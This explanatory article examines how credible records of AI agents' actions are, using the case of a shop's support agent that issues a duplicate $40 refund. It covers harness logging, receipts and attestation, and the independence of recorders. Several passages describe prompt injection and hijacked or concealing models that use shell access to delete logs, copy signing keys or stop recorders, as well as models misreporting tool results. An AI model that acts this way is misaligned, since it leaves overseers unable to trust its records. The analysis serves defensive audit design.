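# Independence requirements for attesting to the actions of an AI agent

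## What happens when an AI agent acts, and where can it be recorded?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, edit software and query databases, often with no person watching each step. Someone who later wants to know what an agent did has to consult a record. A component of the system writes that record, and the organisation that controls the component is often the one that runs the agent and would take the blame for a mistake. Independence requirements set out how separate the recorder must be from the agent, and from the people who run it, before an outsider has good reason to accept the record.

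The model is the language model, which takes in text and outputs text. The harness is the ordinary program around it, which passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and its infrastructure, and the owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A shop that builds its own support agent is both, but if it rents one from a software vendor it is only the owner. A service is an outside system that the agent's actions reach, such as a payments company. The recorder is whichever component observes an action and writes the record, and the relying party is whoever must decide whether to believe that record.

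### A refund that goes out twice

Suppose a shop's support agent has two tools. One is a shell, which runs any text command on the computer. The other connects to a payments API, which lets software send instructions to a payments company. An employee tells the agent to refund one $40 order, and two $40 refunds go out.

Payments companies block the simplest version of this error. According to *Create a refund*, a page in Stripe's API reference for developers, a refund request fails if it exceeds what remains of the original charge. This example therefore assumes that the customer paid for three $40 orders in a single $120 charge, which leaves room for a second refund.

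The second refund could be an accident. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the harness may resend the request without knowing that the first one succeeded. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the usual protection, in which the sender attaches a unique key to the request and a retry with the same key returns the saved response to the first attempt instead of making a second payment. A harness that leaves out the key, or makes a new one for the retry, can pay twice. The agent's behaviour could also be the cause, for instance if text hidden in the customer's message led the model to send another refund through the shell. The shop would want to know which of these happened, because it would fix a bug in the first case and remove the agent's access to the shell in the second. The first question about any recording arrangement is therefore whether it would show the second refund.

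### The path of one tool call

The harness first sends the model the instruction, the conversation so far, and a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the call contains the tool's name, its arguments in JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and an identifier that links the eventual result to the request. Here the call would name the refund tool and the charge, and give the amount as 4000 because Stripe expects cents.

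Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model only emits the request and other software has to act on it, so no money has moved yet. The harness can record the request, and if the operator rents the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the provider can too. The request's text alone doesn't show whether a refund will follow. One response can contain several requests, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does, so two refund requests may arrive together.

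The harness then parses the call by extracting the name and arguments and matching them to a piece of code. It may apply checks here, such as a spending limit or a pause for human approval. This is a convenient place for a recorder because the harness holds the request and, a moment later, the result. The model's provider cannot observe this stage, so it cannot tell whether the harness dropped the call, altered the amount or ran the code twice. What the harness's own log records depends on where a programmer put the logging line. If that line runs once per tool call, and the retry happens further down in the library that handles network traffic, the log will contain one refund even if the retry issued a second.

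The next stage is execution, which the operating system can record. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. Privilege is the set of permissions that a process holds. An ordinary process can change only certain files, while one with administrator rights can change almost anything on the machine, including log files. Operators often run an agent inside a container, which the US standards agency NIST (2017) describes as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Processes in a container have their own view of files and the network but share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so whoever administers the machine can still watch the container from outside.

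When a refund goes through the payments tool, a recorder in the kernel can log which process opened a connection to the payments company, and when. The amount cannot be read from the network traffic alone because it is encrypted. The number of connections may also differ from the number of refunds, since a program can send several requests over one connection.

An agent's actions are harder to record when it can use a shell. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring agents from outside their own code, distinguishes two kinds of existing monitoring tool. Application-level tools record the model's reasoning and its choice of tool, but cannot follow what happens once a shell command starts other programs. System-level tools record the programs and file accesses, but not why the agent started them. In the paper's example, an agent told to tidy up some code reads a malicious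 web page and inserts a back door. The application-level monitor registers a successful "execute script" call, the system-level monitor registers a shell writing to a file, and neither record looks alarming. The support agent could similarly issue refunds through a script if the shell can read a file containing the password for the payments API. The harness would log only the command that ran the script and whatever the script printed, however many refunds it issued.

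When a request reaches the payments service, the service changes its own state. Stripe creates a refund entry with its own identifier, the amount, the time, the charge it applies to and a status such as "succeeded". Two refunds produce two entries, whatever route the requests took. However, the service has no access to the staff member's instruction, so its records do not show that the second refund was a mistake. The entry has an optional reason field, which accepts only three values (duplicate, fraudulent, or requested by the customer). The sender can attach notes, such as the agent's session number, but the service cannot check them. If the shop's staff, website and agent all use the same password, the service cannot determine which of them sent the request.

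Finally, the harness returns the result to the model as text. It may pass on the service's full response, shorten it, or substitute an error message, and OpenAI leaves the format to the developer. Anthropic notes that the model receives only the tool's description and the returned result, never the code behind the tool. If the network library silently retried the request and caused a second refund, the model still gets one success message, and its closing summary to the customer will mention one refund. Asking the agent what it did would not reveal the second refund, because that refund never entered its input.

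Anthropic can run some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. It can repeat the cycle several times before sending back a list of the tool calls and their results. The operator then has no process of its own to watch, so it has only the provider's report of the action.

The table applies the refund question to each observation point, assuming that every recorder is honest and working, which is open to doubt.

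| Where the recorder sits | The network library retried the request | The agent ran a script in the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | One refund call | One shell command; the refunds appear only if the script's text passed through the conversation |
| Harness, one entry per tool call | One refund call, one success | One shell command and whatever the script printed |
| Operating system | Traffic to the payments service, amounts hidden | The script's process and its traffic, amounts hidden |
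| Payments service | Two refunds | Two refunds |

Only the last row reliably shows the second refund. To establish that this refund was an error, an investigator also needs the original instruction, which is at the start of the path.

### Logs, transcripts, receipts and attestations

People use several words for these records. The broadest is "log", which NIST defines as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. Every row of the table could produce logs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses the narrower term "transcript" for the log of an agent's activity on one task: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls, and the outputs that the tools returned. A transcript is the best source for what the model requested and what text it got back, but a much weaker source for what happened in the world,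 for the reasons just given.

A receipt here is a signed record of one action, and it depends on a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. NIST's *Hash function* glossary entry adds that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from the data with a secret key. NIST's *digital signature* entry says that a properly implemented signature lets others check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it since, and makes it harder for the signer to deny signing it later. A third party can check the signature without having the secret key. A receipt for the first refund might hold the amount, the charge and the time under the payments company's signature.

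An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something happened or is the case. A receipt is one kind of attestation, but others make broader claims, such as that an agent issued exactly one refund on Tuesday. Vouching for that is harder than vouching for a single refund, because the signer must know about every refund the agent issued that day.

Remote attestation provides evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. An attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine that is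 not in a known good state. In the shop, remote attestation could show that the approved version of the recording software was running, but not, on its own, how many refunds went out. The document also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice the relying party makes.

### Who relies on the record

The shop, as owner, wants its $40 back and wants to know whether to keep using the agent. An incident investigator wants to know the order of events and the cause. If the shop rents the agent and the vendor denies responsibility, a court may have to decide between the shop's records and the vendor's. Evaluators, who test agents before or after release, also depend on records, and researchers have examined this use most closely.

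Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a test which reports only pass or fail cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. An agent may pass by copying the answer, or fail because a tool was broken. It may do well in tests but badly with real customers. It may also do harm and still score respectably. In one of their examples, which is close to the shop's problem, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They recommend examining the inputs, execution and outputs of each run. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that runs many agents through common tests, had already found such cases by automated log analysis, including a refund to a simulated airline customer that exceeded the authorised amount.

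For a case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Language models reviewed the logs first, and people then checked each flagged task. Half of the 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores. That comparison is based on only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

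The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. One model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and these refusals were counted as failures in the pass rate.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make reading logs unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also defend using language models to read other models' logs, since looking for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting over thousands of steps. They call log analysis necessary but do not claim that it is sufficient. Their argument seems sound as far as it goes, but they assume that the log accurately records what the agent did.

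Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a leaderboard whose records included actions the agent had not taken. The airline test keeps a list of every action that its simulated environment executes. To grade a run, the grading program replays the correct actions through the same environment, which adds them to the list. The leaderboard then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Kirgis and colleagues ran their case study on the same leaderboard's harness, so the error may also have affected their records, although Liu counted it only in the public archive. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and posted a notice telling users to remove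 the grader's actions. As of 3 November 2026, the archived records had not changed.

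## What makes a record of an agent's actions credible?

The leaderboard's records contained actions that no agent had taken. A record can also omit an action, change after it is written, or name the wrong agent, and a safeguard against one of these errors may not prevent the others. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) define "agent nonrepudiation" as the property that neither an agent nor its operator can later deny or alter the record of what the agent did. For each action, they want to establish that it occurred, what its inputs and outputs were, where it came in the sequence, and which agent performed it. They treat completeness as a further requirement. In all, a relying party has six properties to check: accuracy, completeness, integrity, order, attribution, and consistency.

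### Six properties and how each can fail

An accurate entry matches what happened. The shop's log would be inaccurate if it recorded the second refund as $4, or listed it as rejected when the payments company had paid it.

A complete record includes every action. If the second refund goes out and the harness writes nothing, every entry in the log may be accurate and the shop will still reach the wrong answer. In financial auditing, *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), distinguishes whether recorded transactions occurred from whether the accounts include every transaction. An auditor can confirm that a recorded refund occurred by starting from the entry and looking for the payment, but to find a missing refund, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the bank statement, and look for the entry.

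Entries often go missing from a record without anyone intending it. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two programs writing to one log at the same time silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight programs lost 31.32%. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, doesn't save some of the model's replies. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved records indicated a gap.

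Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that reading an agent's log more carefully cannot rule out omitted actions. Suppose an agent issues two refunds but logs only the first. Its log is identical to the one it would have produced if it had issued only one. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, although the claim "the agent issued exactly one refund" is true in only one of them. The only safe verdict is that the log cannot settle the question. Numbering the entries helps only a little. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that sequence numbers can expose a message lost in transit, but they do not specify which events should have produced a message.

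Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since the recorder wrote it. The shop's log would lose integrity if an employee deleted the entry for the second refund after the customer complained.

The order and timing of events matter when the shop asks what caused an action and whether it was permitted. Suppose the agent sent the second refund at 10:02 and a manager approved it at 10:05. If the log records the refund at 10:06, an unauthorised payment looks authorised. Even small clock errors can change the apparent order of events. In an example that Zhao and colleagues construct, a server logs a person's approval of an email four seconds before the mail gateway logs the delivery. If the gateway's clock ran five seconds slow, the delivery would appear to come first.

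Attribution ties an action to the agent that performed it. It fails if the shop's website issued the second refund but the record names the support agent, which can easily happen when both use the same password. Sharing credentials appears to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

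Consistency means that every reader sees the same record. A vendor could show the shop a log with one refund and an investigator a log with two, and each copy might look fine on its own. *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that whoever runs a log can also omit matching entries from search results, by accident or on purpose, so an owner who searches for refunds may see fewer than the log holds.

### "Unchanged since it was written" and "true when written"

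A tamper-proof log, which vendors sometimes offer as proof of what an agent did, protects an entry only after the recorder has written it. If the harness sends two refunds but writes "one refund", the entry is wrong even if nobody alters it afterward.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain, which links each entry in a record to the one before so that later edits become visible, can also reveal a record that was false when written. They added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but the researchers found all 28 falsehoods by comparing the records with a log kept outside the harness. Because they had planted the falsehoods, the experiment shows what a hash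 chain can detect, but not how often real harnesses write false records.

Some proposals for such protections state this limit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for securing robots controlled by language models, guarantees that edits to its log will be detectable but assumes that a trusted component created the entries correctly. It adds that security designs often describe audit integrity too broadly.

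Subtle changes to a record can be hard to detect from its contents alone. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether the records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while another flagged 85% and 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers had screened the changes for subtlety, so clumsier forgeries would presumably be easier to catch.

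### Five questions about independence

If readers cannot judge a record from its contents, they have to consider how it came about. Independence is a matter of five questions:

- Who observes the action?
- Who holds the signing key?
- Who stores the record?
- Who administers the recorder?
- Who gains from a false entry?

The observer matters because a recorder that gets its refund data only from the harness will repeat the harness's omissions. Anyone with the signing key can create new entries that look genuine, and anyone who stores the record can delete or withhold it. An administrator can switch the recorder off, or change what it captures, without altering any stored entry. Knowing who would gain from a false record helps the reader decide which errors to look for. For example, a vendor that might have to repay $40 would prefer a log with only one refund, or a log in which the shop's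 employee asked for both.

An arrangement can be independent on some of these questions and not on others. If the shop copies its harness log to an outside archive, someone else stores the record, but the harness still makes the observations. K-Veritas, a tool that Keita and Homan built, instead places the signing key with an outside service. It records the session on the user's own machine and sends the service only a 64-character fingerprint to sign. The user cannot forge the signature, but the service signs without having observed anything, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that a compromised operating system could feed the recorder false data.

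*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that must sign every request that needs a credential. The component therefore observes those requests itself, and it signs the records with a key that the agent never holds. The machine's administrator can still stop the component, although this leaves a detectable gap. For actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, the component has to rely on the harness's report, which it labels as such.

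Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest score becomes the overall grade, so an audit that relied on the agent's own account would get 0 even if a regulator appointed the auditor. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean result only has to find one weak point. That makes sense for deliberate deception, but it seems too strict for a shop that merely suspects a software bug, because a log that nobody has a reason to falsify may be good enough for finding one.

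Under any scheme, readers learn very little from the word "verified" by itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses it also state who the verifier is, where the evidence came from and how separate the verifier is from the agent.

### How much is a clean record worth?

Suppose that, before looking at any log, the shop thinks there is a 2% chance that a given order involved a hidden second refund. It then reads a clean record, meaning one that lists a single refund. This should reassure the shop only to the extent that a second refund would have made the record look different. Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

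P(second refund | clean) = P(second refund) × P(clean | second refund) ÷ P(clean)

The last term, P(clean), is the overall chance of a clean record, summed over the cases with and without a second refund. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the recorder never invents a refund, so the record is always clean when there was only one.

Take first a recorder outside the agent's control that misses 1% of refunds. The revised probability is (0.02 × 0.01) ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 1), which is about 0.02%. Now take a recorder that a misbehaving agent would suppress 90% of the time. The calculation becomes (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 1), or about 1.8%. The same result is easier to see with 10,000 orders, of which 200 involve a hidden second refund:

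| | Recorder that misses 1% | Recorder the agent suppresses 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Second refund, but clean record | 2 | 180 |
| No second refund, clean record | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Chance of a second refund, given a clean record | 2 in 9,802 (0.02%) | 180 in 9,980 (1.8%) |

The shop learns almost nothing from the log that the agent can suppress, even though its clean record might be identical to the other log's.

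These numbers are only illustrative, and a real investigator would rarely know the suppression rate. The rate also depends on what the investigator suspects, so the same log can be good evidence against one explanation and useless against another. The 90% applies if the agent misbehaved and hid it. If the shop suspects instead that the network library retried the request, the relevant rate is how often the log would miss a retry. That could be almost never, or always if the harness writes one entry per tool call.

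### Why two records may count as little more than one

A second record can greatly reduce the chance that a refund goes unrecorded. If two recorders each miss 1% of refunds and their misses are independent, both will miss the same refund only 0.01% of the time. Two records that show no refund would then lower the chance of a hidden one from 2% to about 0.0002%.

The credibility of a record depends on the recorders being independent of each other as well as of the agent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on combining reports from imperfect sources, gives the usual formal definition of independence, in which each source's report depends only on the fact it reports on and not on other sources' reports. Two recorders that get their information from the same network library don't meet this definition, because a refund that the library doesn't report will be missing from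 both records.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for such cases. If each recorder misses a refund with probability p, the probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.9, one recorder would miss 100 out of 10,000 hidden refunds, and both would miss about 90 of them. The chance of a hidden refund is then 0.018% after two clean records, compared with 0.020% after one.

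Adding more recorders of the same kind is not enough to make a record credible. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling, in which n reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, although those judges were rating text, not auditing agents. The PCAOB similarly does not let human auditors make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

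Failures may still be correlated after every shared component is removed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The 0.0002% figure is therefore best read as a lower limit.

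Dai and colleagues deliberately caused a shared failure by inserting code, in 14 runs, that changed a failing test result into a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. An outside log of the traffic between the harness and the model contained the same false result, so the two records agreed. A second outside log recorded each process's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. This log revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, because the exit codes came from the operating system and had not passed through the inserted code.

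### Can the entity that acts ever attest?

*The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, a newsletter essay about AI agents in companies, draws a much stronger conclusion, that "self-reporting is not evidence; it's a claim". It compares an agent's log to a company auditing its own books, or a police officer who is the only witness to the handling of evidence. It argues that storing the log securely doesn't help, because the problem arises when the agent's platform generates the log.

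The point about storage is right, and the aider experiment supports it. The essay is also right that an agent's clean log is poor evidence of good behaviour, as the 1.8% figure illustrates. But the general principle goes too far, as auditing illustrates. The PCAOB describes evidence from independent sources as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, which is a difference of degree. Auditors may use records that the company produced if they test whether those records are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over them. They may not rely only on staff's answers to questions.

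Self-reports also carry weight when they go against the writer's interest. Suppose the log from which the agent omits 90% of second refunds does list one. If the log falsely lists a second refund for only one order in 1,000, then by Bayes' theorem the entry raises the probability of a second refund from 2% to about 67%. An agent's own entry can therefore help to show that it broke a rule, but a missing entry cannot clear the agent. Zhao and colleagues find the same asymmetry.

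Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party never records an action it did not take, but the leaderboard error shows that real records can break this assumption. If the log contained invented refunds for one order in 100, the 67% would fall to 17%. Credibility also depends on whose interest an entry serves. If a vendor's log shows that its agent sent two refunds on its own initiative, the entry counts against the vendor and is fairly credible. If the log shows that the shop's employee asked for both, the entry favors the vendor, and the shop should want it confirmed.

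A self-report can also become useful when another party's records confirm it. A harness entry that includes the payments company's refund identifier is easy to check against that company's records. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log records the permission it relied on, the authorisation server's log confirms that a person granted it, and the mail gateway's log confirms that the email was delivered. The agent's entry is useful because it links the permission to the delivery.

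The essay argues that agents, unlike people, leave few such traces because they act so quickly that a single platform may hold the only record. This fairly describes an agent editing files on one machine, but not the refund, which leaves an entry at the payments company however fast the agent works. A sequel, *A Decision Trace Is Not a Log*, claims that only an independent observer in the path of every action can record who authorised it. But in the email example, the authorisation comes from a server that the email never passes through.

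However, checking the entries an agent chose to write will never reveal the ones it left out. The shop can confirm every refund in the harness log and still miss the second $40, unless it also checks each refund on the payments company's list against the log. An agent's own log can therefore establish quite a lot about what the agent did, but showing that it did nothing else requires another source.

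## Why is a recorder inside the agent's own process weak evidence?

An agent's log usually comes from code that runs in the same process as its harness. *Notarized Agents* lists five commercial monitoring products that record this way, including LangSmith and Langfuse. This setup takes only a few lines of code and lets the recorder read everything the harness handles, but anything that can change the harness can also change the record. How much this matters depends on who would want to change the record and what they can access.

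### How a harness records its own work

The recorder usually wraps functions. A harness has a function for each thing it does, such as calling the model or running the refund tool. The recorder replaces each of these functions with a new one that writes an entry, calls the original, writes a second entry and returns the result. The rest of the program runs as before.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging framework for Python agents that does this while the program is running. It wraps each of the agent's public methods, the functions that other code is meant to call. Before a call, the wrapper records the method's name, the time and a summary of the arguments. Afterwards it records the duration and a summary of the result, or the error if the call failed. If the model's reply contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper stores that too. AgentTrace also replaces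 functions in common web-request, database and cache libraries with versions that log the harness's traffic with other systems.

AgentTrace writes to local files and can export its entries through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry records each piece of work as a span, which has a start and an end. Under its *Tracing SDK* specification, the software runs callbacks, which are functions the developer has registered, whenever a span starts or ends. One of these callbacks collects the finished spans for export.

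LangSmith, a commercial product from LangChain, works in much the same way. LangChain's *Custom instrumentation* explains that a developer can label a function as traceable, or wrap the software that contacts the model so that every call leaves a record. A lower-level interface lets the program create entries and fill in their inputs and outputs itself, so an entry can describe a call that never happened.

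Some kits, including two described in *Notarized Agents*, also sign the entries. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent holds the signing key. In the Agent Passport System, the agent signs receipts for its own actions. The paper reports that the makers of Pipelock, a product that signs from a separate process, rank in-process signing as the weakest of three arrangements, below a separate signer run by the operator and an independent third party. Pipelock's makers have an interest in that ranking, but the reasons for it are sound.

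### Records that go missing without any interference

A wrapper records only calls to the function it wraps. Wrapping the web library can reveal retries that a log with one entry per tool call would miss, but not retries inside the wrapped function. A script that the agent starts from the shell runs in a new process, which normally has no wrappers.

Crashes also remove entries. OpenTelemetry's batch exporter handles only finished spans, so a crash halfway through a refund leaves no span for it. Finished spans wait in memory for up to five seconds by default, and a crash destroys those too. Even without a crash, the queue drops any spans that arrive when it is full (2,048 spans by default), and the software discards the whole batch if an export fails. AgentTrace's local files should preserve more after a crash, because the wrapper writes its first entry before the action begins.

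LangSmith sends its records from a background thread, which runs alongside the program's main work. LangChain's *What does the "incomplete" status mean in LangSmith traces?* explains that a trace, the set of records for one operation, stays marked "incomplete" if the server never receives its end. This can happen because the process stopped or the network failed, and LangSmith doesn't retry automatically. Langfuse warns of similar losses in short-lived cloud programs. The "incomplete" label alerts the reader that the end is missing, but if the start of an action never arrived either, the action has no entry at all.

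Operators also leave records out deliberately, to save money. LangSmith keeps every trace by default, but one setting can reduce this to any share, including none, according to LangChain's *Set a sampling rate for traces*. An example configuration in the OpenTelemetry specification keeps all checkouts, none of the routine health checks and 10% of most other traffic. At 10%, the shop would have no trace for nine in ten of its support conversations. An investigator would probably notice that whole conversations were missing, but a single span missing from a saved trace is harder to spot. Very long runs can also lose records, because LangSmith rejects anything beyond 25,000 entries in one trace, according to LangChain's *Observability concepts*.

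These are sensible choices for monitoring software. AlSayyad and colleagues make it a design rule that logging failures never stop the agent, and LangChain uses the background thread to avoid slowing the application. But a shop that wanted a complete record of refunds would need a harness that blocks any refund it cannot log.

The surviving entries record the harness's requests and the responses it received. In AgentTrace, "complete" means that the function returned without an error. For each call, AlSayyad and colleagues list details such as the number of arguments, the type of the result and the duration, so such a summary might omit the refund amount. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a proposal for signing tool calls outside the agent's process, separates calls rejected before execution from calls that ran and failed. That would help the shop, but neither label fits a refund whose confirmation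 was lost on the way back, because the harness has no confirmation of whether the payment went through. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) addresses tools that fail without reporting an error. It compares a tool's response with a stated expectation and attaches a note of both values if they differ, but the check still depends on what the tool returned.

### What other code in the process can change

AgentTrace installs its wrappers by replacing functions in a running program, and any other code in the process can restore the originals. LangSmith is even easier to switch off. LangChain's *How do I disable or toggle LangSmith tracing during execution?* gives a short instruction that stops tracing for a chosen block of code. Developers use it to limit the volume of data, but malicious code in the harness could use it too.

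The recorder also shares the permissions of the process it runs in. If it can write to a log file, so can everything else in the harness. AgentTrace describes its log files as append-only, but that is true only if the operating system enforces it. Entries already sent to a remote server are safer. However, LangChain lets customers delete traces early, so the shop should find out whether the key stored with its harness allows this.

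A recorder that signs entries inside the agent's process needs access to the signing key. Other code in that process can copy the key from memory or call the signing function on a false entry. Copying the key is worse because whoever has it can forge entries later and on another machine.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that lets agents from different organisations check one another. Before an agent acts, a monitor compares its model, web-search tool and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) with approved versions. In the paper's simulation, the monitor and the agents run in one process, and the monitor does not sign the results of these checks. Nguyen and Husain write that a signature "would add nothing here" because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. Their conclusion is sensible, since a signature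 is of little use when one program both makes a statement and reads it.

In the tests, the system stopped every attempt to swap in a different model when it used the checks, and none when it didn't. However, the attackers never tried to tamper with the monitor, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that it could not withstand someone who controlled the machine. They also released a package in which agents send signed reports of their configuration to other organisations. A signature is useful there because the report goes to another organisation, but the agent's own machine still produces the report, and a compromised machine can produce a false one. Their signed log has the same limit. They note that anyone who held its key could construct a different history that passed every check.

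### The model is not the harness

*The Control Point Is in the Wrong Place*, a newsletter essay by the builder of a tool that intercepts agents' requests, objects to recorders of this kind because "the hook and the agent share a trust boundary". It grants that they serve real purposes, but counts their output as self-reporting. The harness is reporting on itself in this way, but the model often is not.

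A remotely served model runs on the provider's computers and exchanges text with the harness. It cannot access the harness's memory, so it cannot remove a wrapper, copy a key or skip a line of logging code. When it calls the refund tool, the wrapper logs the call regardless of what the model later outputs about it. The model can affect the record only through the tools that the harness runs for it.

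Writers on agent security often blur the distinction between being outside the agent's language model and being outside its process. Nguyen and Husain, for example, describe their monitor as operating outside the model and as running in the same process as the agent. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who took "outside" to mean outside the process would think the monitor much better protected than it is.

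Suppose the shop's agent has only a refund tool, which accepts a charge number and an amount. A customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them and requests a second refund. The harness logs the request. If the harness treats the two fields as plain data, nothing the model writes in them can erase the entry. The model might report only one refund to the employee, but the log would list two calls, so the in-process log is fairly strong evidence of what the model did in this case.

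If the agent has a shell on the same computer, with the harness's permissions, the model can write a command that edits the log file or stops the harness. It can also read the signing key if the key is in a file or in an environment variable, a setting that programs normally pass on to any program they start. LangSmith reads its access key from such a variable. Some systems also let one program alter the memory of another that the same user started. The wrapper may well record the command, but if the entry is in a local file, the command can delete it. If the entry is a span waiting in memory, stopping the harness destroys it.

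| Could the model, through its tools... | Refund tool only | Shell with the harness's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| make a refund that the harness doesn't log? | No, apart from errors such as silent retries | Yes, with a script that has the payments password |
| edit or delete the log file? | No | Yes |
| copy the signing key? | No | Yes, if it is in a readable file or setting |
| stop the recorder? | No | Yes, by stopping the harness |
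| misdescribe its actions in a message? | Yes | Yes |

Coding agents commonly work in the second way, because they need a shell to run and test programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces its own monitoring data. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, it sets many of the details itself, including the name of the tool it used. An operator can reduce the danger by running the shell in a container that cannot reach the harness or its files. This would protect the log from the shell, but the log still wouldn't show everything a script did inside the container.

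### Bugs, hijacked agents and people with a motive

*Notarized Agents* argues that a compromised or buggy agent's traces are untrustworthy because the code that misbehaves also writes them. This is too broad for bugs, because if the shop's refund function has an error, the wrapper around it usually still works and records the failure. The log goes wrong when the bug is in the recorder or in something the recorder doesn't observe, such as the retry, or when the bug crashes the process. Bugs also aren't designed to avoid detection, so the shop can issue 100 test refunds, count the entries and reasonably estimate how many refunds the log misses.

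Such a test is much less informative about a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instructions, or about a model that conceals an action for its own reasons. Either may log every test refund and then delete the entry for a stolen one, if its tools allow it (see the table).

An operator with a motive to falsify the log doesn't need these tricks, because it can rewrite the harness, set the sampling rate to zero for one customer, or sign a false entry with its own key. Giving the model narrower tools doesn't prevent this. If the shop rents its agent from a vendor and the two disagree about who caused the second refund, the vendor's in-process log is weak evidence even if the model could never have altered it.

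### Catching a model that invents tool results

For some purposes, the recorder's position hardly matters. A model sometimes claims to have used a tool it never called, or misreports what a tool returned. To catch this, the harness only needs a record the model cannot write to.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system built on this idea. The runtime, which is Basu's term for the harness, carries out each tool call and stores a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results, and a few facts such as the names of email senders. It gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. The model tags each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and a separate program checks the claim against that receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt lists three,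 the program flags the claim.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and looking for differences caught 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean responses.

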